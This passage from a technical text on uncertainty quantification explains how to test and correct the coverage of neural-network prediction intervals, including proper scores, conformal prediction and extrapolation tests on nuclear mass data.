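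Random validation points are no better for deciding when to stop training. Huang, Wendt and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy*, trained a network on computed energies, so they knew the right answer everywhere. Two versions saved during the same training run had validation errors within 0.1% of each other, but the one that fitted its training data less well extrapolated better.

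### Scoring coverage and width together

Besides coverage, a test should report the intervals' average width and a proper score. A score is proper if, on average, a forecaster does best by stating the true distribution. For a 95% interval from $l$ to $u$ and an observed value $y$, the interval score is

$$S=(u-l)+40\times\begin{cases} l-y & \text{if } y<l\\ 0 & \text{if } l\le y\le u\\ y-u & \text{if } y>u.\end{cases}$$

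Lower scores are better. The factor of 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the probability that a 95% interval misses the true value. With this factor, the 95% interval has the lowest expected score.

The CRPS, used earlier for the transformer, judges the whole predictive distribution. If $F(z)$ is the stated probability that the observation is at most $z$, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\int\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

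where $\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}$ is 1 if $z\ge y$ and 0 otherwise. For a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error, so it has the units of the measured quantity.

The three polynomials fitted to the sine give these results for an observation on the curve at $x=3$. The last row is for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Forecast | Width of 95% interval | Covers the truth | Interval score | CRPS |
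|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.69 | no | 87.5 | 2.42 |
| Quadratic | 2.96 | no | 44.5 | 2.09 |
| Cubic | 15.8 | yes | 15.8 | 1.12 |
| Standard normal | 3.92 | yes | 3.9 | 0.24 |

Both scores rank the four forecasts in the same order, but the interval score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The line's interval score is more than five times the cubic's, while its CRPS is only about twice as large. The interval score is therefore more useful for a safety margin, where a confident miss is the serious mistake, but neither score replaces measuring coverage by distance from the training data.

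### How many cases a coverage test needs

If $n$ test cases are independent and the true coverage is $c$, the number of covered cases has a binomial distribution. Grosso and colleagues give its variance as $nc(1-c)$, so the measured coverage has an sd of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}.$$

| Independent cases | Sd of measured coverage at $c=95\%$ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 points |
| 55 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points |
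| 500 | 1.0 point |

With 20 cases, even a perfect result is weak evidence, because a method with a true coverage of 86% would still cover all 20 about one time in twenty. It takes about 76 cases for a measured coverage of 90% to be two standard deviations below 95%.

Errors in neighbouring measurements are usually correlated, as in the COVID-19 counts, so the measurements provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If errors persist for about two weeks, 140 days of data are equivalent to roughly ten independent cases, and the standard deviation of the measured coverage is 6.9 percentage points. Splitting the results by distance leaves even fewer independent cases in each group.

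Refitting the network with different random seeds shows how much the interval depends on the training run, but it does not add independent test cases, because every run predicts the same observations from the same data. Independent repetitions require new data sets, which a simulation can supply. With real data, the nearest substitute is to withhold several separate blocks of observations.

### Four methods on the same problem

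Haußmann and colleagues published a test of this kind in May 2026, using a toy regression. They compared the BNN fitted by MFVI with a GP, an ordinary network with conformal intervals (a correction explained below) and a repulsive ensemble. All four methods came close to nominal coverage inside the training range but lost it once the test included points outside that range.

Inside the training range, the pulls (the errors divided by the stated standard deviations) were centred on zero with a standard deviation near 1, as they should be. Over the full set of test points, they were more spread out and were no longer normally distributed.

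The full set still included the points inside the training range, so these results understate the failure outside it. If a third of the points had been outside and overall coverage had fallen from 95% to 80%, coverage outside would have been 50%. The experiment used one toy function, so it cannot rank the methods for other problems. But it shows that four quite different methods can all pass the usual test and still fail outside the training range, so their agreement inside that range is no reason to trust any of them beyond it.

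### Nuclei measured after the prediction

Nuclear mass tables also allow a test on real extrapolation. Physicists publish a new Atomic Mass Evaluation (AME) every few years, and the later tables contain nuclei that nobody had measured when the earlier ones appeared. In *Validating neural-network refinements of nuclear mass models*, Utama and Piekarewicz (2017) trained a BNN on the 2012 table to correct two theories, HFB-19 and Duflo–Zuker. They had already submitted their predictions for publication when they learned of the 2016 table, so they could not have tuned the network to its 46 new nuclei. We can calculate the coverage from their published errors and standard deviations.

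| | HFB-19 | Duflo–Zuker |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error before correction, MeV | 1.093 | 1.018 |
| Typical error after correction, MeV | 0.587 | 0.479 |
| Average stated sd, MeV | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Within one sd (68% expected) | 39 of 46 (85%) | 35 of 46 (76%) |
| Within two sds (95% expected) | 46 of 46 | 46 of 46 |

If the cases were independent, a correct one-standard-deviation interval would contain about 31 of the 46, give or take 3. The Duflo–Zuker result is compatible with that, while the HFB-19 intervals look somewhat too wide. The comparison is less clear because 17 of the measurements have experimental errors above 0.4 MeV. Among the other 29, each version's intervals contained 23, or 79%. No value fell outside a 95% interval, so the interval score is the average width, which is 3.1 MeV for HFB-19 and 2.0 MeV for Duflo–Zuker. The Duflo–Zuker forecast is better, although the two have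 the same coverage at the 95% level.

In a larger comparison, Neufcourt, Cao and colleagues (2018, *Bayesian approach to model-based extrapolation of nuclear observables*) corrected twelve theories' predictions of the energy needed to remove two neutrons from a nucleus, using either a GP with an RBF kernel or a BNN with one layer of 30 tanh units. They trained on 537 values from the 2003 table and tested on 55 values that had appeared by 2016.

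In the coverage plots for six of the theories, coverage with both the GP and the BNN was slightly above nominal for five and below nominal for the sixth, HFB-24. Its developers had fitted it to a 2012 table that closely matched the training data, so its errors on those data were unusually small. Both corrections were fitted to those small errors, which made their intervals too narrow for new nuclei. The cubic's intervals were also too narrow when its noise sd was estimated from its own residuals.

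The GP's predictions were more dependable than the BNN's. With only the numbers of protons and neutrons as inputs, the BNN increased the typical error for three of the twelve theories. It reduced the error for all twelve once Neufcourt and colleagues left out the light nuclei and added inputs for the distance to the nearest "magic" numbers, at which nuclei are especially stable. But on four nuclei measured later, it made the predictions of five theories worse. The two methods also disagreed far from the data. For tin, the GP's predictions implied that a nucleus can hold up to around 120 neutrons, while the most cautious reading of the BNN put the limit at around 104. Two runs of the BNN's sampler could give visibly different curves in this region, even with a million draws each.

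These are the most encouraging coverage results for BNNs beyond their training data, but Neufcourt and colleagues point out that their test nuclei lay relatively close to the training nuclei. With 55 cases, the sampling standard deviation of the coverage is 2.9 percentage points at the 95% level and 6.3 at the 68% level, so coverage "slightly above nominal" could be due to chance.

The same group preferred GPs in *Quantified limits of the nuclear landscape* (2020) because they gave similar errors with more faithful uncertainty and far fewer parameters. Small test sets remained a problem. *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies* (2019) measured coverage on 14 new nuclei, so a single miss changes the coverage by seven percentage points. *Uncertainty Quantification of Mass Models using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (2023) used 318 new values of the energy needed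 to remove one neutron. It combined six theories without a network, and its 68% intervals, 0.48 MeV wide on average, were about the right size for the new data. Separate fits for each chain of related nuclei matched the training data better but needed wider intervals for the new values.

More recent work has focused on accuracy. On the 23 nuclei measured since 2022, Liu and colleagues report a typical error of 0.529 MeV for an existing BNN mass table and 0.468 MeV for a weighted average of their four corrected theories. *Nuclear mass prediction using bidirectional recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports errors by extrapolation distance. A network that processes chains of neighbouring nuclei was about 40% more accurate than an ordinary one at the same distance. Reporting coverage the same way would show where the intervals stop being reliable.

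### Conformal prediction

If the intervals fail a test, the withheld data can be used to correct them. Conformal prediction does this without assuming that the network, its prior or its noise model is right:

1. Set aside $n$ measurements that played no part in training. They form the calibration set.
2. Divide each one's absolute error by the model's stated sd at that input, to get the score $s_i=|y_i-f(x_i)|/\sigma(x_i)$.
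3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $0.95(n+1)$ rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. At a new input $x$, report the interval $f(x)\pm q\,\sigma(x)$.

With 100 calibration points, $q$ is the 96th smallest score, and it replaces the usual factor of 1.96. At least 19 points are needed, because with fewer the rank of $q$ exceeds the number of scores and the interval becomes infinite.

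The method relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The interval contains the new observation when its score is among the $k$ smallest, which happens with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, or $96/101=95.05\%$ here. The proof does not depend on why the model makes errors, so it holds even for a very bad model, though the intervals will then be wide.

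The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets and new cases. For one calibration set of 100 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. The 95% is also an average over inputs, so the intervals may contain the true value too often in one region and too rarely in another.

The guarantee does not extend beyond the range of the calibration data. Suppose we calibrate the straight line with 100 new noisy readings of the sine between $-1$ and 1. The line fits well there, so $q$ is about 1.9, and the interval at $x=3$ is about $2.66\pm0.34$, which misses the true value of 0.14. Ten thousand more readings from the same range would barely change the interval, because a case at $x=3$ is not exchangeable with cases between $-1$ and 1. The conformal network in the comparison by Haußmann and colleagues failed outside the training range for this reason. Someone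 with a few dozen measurements from outside the range can calibrate on those instead, and the guarantee then holds for new cases of the same kind.

### Conformal intervals for PINNs

*A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) applied these steps to PINNs. For a two-dimensional Allen–Cahn equation, it used 300 noisy observations for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing. Besides B-PINNs and dropout, it tested two simple substitutes for the standard deviation: the distance from an input to its nearest training points, and the same distance measured in the network's last hidden layer. The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals.

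| Source of $\sigma(x)$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B-PINN, HMC | 76% | 95% |
| B-PINN, MFVI | 99% | 94% |
| Dropout | 42% | 97% |
| Distance between inputs | 100% | 96% |
| Distance in the hidden layer | 84% | 95% |

After correction, all the coverage values are within one sampling standard deviation of 95%. If the errors are roughly normal, the HMC intervals had to become about 1.7 times as wide to achieve this, and the dropout intervals about 3.5 times as wide. On a three-dimensional equation, the correction based on hidden-layer distance raised coverage from 12% to 92%.

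The low starting value for HMC may come from the formula for its standard deviation rather than from the sampler. As printed, the formula includes only the disagreement among the sampled networks, not the measurement noise. If the test values were noisy, as the description suggests, even an exact interval for the function would have covered too few of them.

A second experiment shows that intervals can have good coverage on average but poor coverage in some regions. It used data from a damped oscillator with three short stretches of extra noise. Standard conformal intervals covered 94% of all test points but only 76% of those in the noisy stretches. The paper's remedy is to train another function to predict the size of the scores at each input, divide the scores by that prediction, and then calibrate as before. This raised coverage in the noisy stretches to 94% and reduced the average interval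 width over the whole range from 0.95 to 0.66.

In all these experiments, the calibration and test points came from the same region as the training points. The local version can learn that errors are larger around $t=2$ only because it has data there. The study therefore gives good reason to recalibrate a B-PINN within the region its data covers, where the raw intervals were often badly wrong, but it provides no evidence about extrapolation.

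### When the new inputs come from elsewhere

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to inputs that are distributed differently in calibration and use. Their method gives each calibration score a weight,

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)},$$

the density of the new inputs at $x$ divided by that of the calibration inputs. The new case also gets a weight, attached to an infinite score, and $q$ becomes the 95% point of the weighted scores. A furnace operator who took most readings at low temperatures but will mostly run hot can correct the intervals this way.

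The guarantee holds only if the relation between input and output, including its noise, stays the same and the ratio of densities is known. In practice, the ratio has to be estimated. The calibration data must also cover everywhere the new inputs can fall. With 100 calibration points of weight 1, a new case with a weight above 5.3 accounts for more than 5% of the total, and its interval is infinite. At $x=3$ the calibration density in the sine example is zero, so the weight has no finite value and the method can return only the whole real line, which is correct but useless to an engineer.

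Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different method in 2021 for predictions that arrive one after another. It adjusts the permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.05-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and the user chooses the step $\gamma$. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next interval. The share of misses approaches 5% in the long run, however the data behave. The condition is that each outcome becomes known soon enough to correct later predictions.

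The method therefore suits forecasts for tomorrow better than forecasts made in August for December. It can also react slowly. In the Omicron week, seven misses in a row with $\gamma=0.005$ would have lowered the nominal miss rate from 5% to 1.7%, widening a normal interval by only about 22%. With $\gamma=0.05$, the interval would have become infinite after two misses.

### When there are no outside data

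Often nobody can measure anything outside the training range, but the user can still test the intervals on synthetic data. The user chooses several functions that the real one might resemble, generates data from each at the real inputs with realistic noise, runs the whole fitting procedure and measures coverage at the distance of interest. Haußmann and colleagues describe tests of this kind in particle physics, where researchers repeat a full analysis on many synthetic data sets with a known answer. The results for each function should stay separate, because average coverage over a line and a sine, for example, would describe neither case.

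Huang and colleagues treated energies computed from a nuclear theory as the true values. They trained on about 2,800 nuclei from the measured region and checked the predictions on some 7,300 nuclei beyond it. Their method trains one network on inputs shifted by many different reference points and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty. In the chains of nuclei they show, bands of three standard deviations contained the computed values. Far from the data, an ensemble of 2,789 separately trained networks gave bands up to a hundred times wider.

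They conclude that the ensemble greatly overstates the uncertainty. That is only partly convincing, because all the ensemble's members reproduced the training data well, and nothing in those data rules out the members that predicted badly outside them. When Huang and colleagues trained the first method on real measurements, its bands also widened enormously within a short distance. The method had passed the test on a smooth computed truth, but that test had not shown how it would behave on real data.

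One can also fit the model under several priors, including some of those designed to keep the intervals wide, and show the resulting intervals side by side. Where the intervals agree, the choice among those priors hardly matters, though all of them may share a mistake. Where they disagree, as the GP and the BNN did for tin, the data cannot show which is right, and readers should see the disagreement. Averaging the results by marginal likelihood can hide it, as it would have for the three polynomials.

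A user can also widen the interval by hand. Giving a reason for the extra width, rather than just doubling every standard deviation, lets readers check whether it is justified. Neufcourt and colleagues, for example, suggest an extra error term for HFB-24 because a theory fitted to the same data will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere. A comparison with nuclei that the theory's developers had not used could justify removing that term.

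Sometimes it is better to make no forecast, because even a correct interval can be too wide for the user's purpose. According to studies cited by Utama and Piekarewicz, modelling how stars make heavy elements requires nuclear masses accurate to about 0.1 MeV. For indium, their best network's standard deviation grew by about a fifth with each additional neutron and reached 1.24 MeV for the isotope with 88 neutrons. Even if that standard deviation is correct, the prediction is about twelve times too uncertain for this purpose, and the mass has to be measured.
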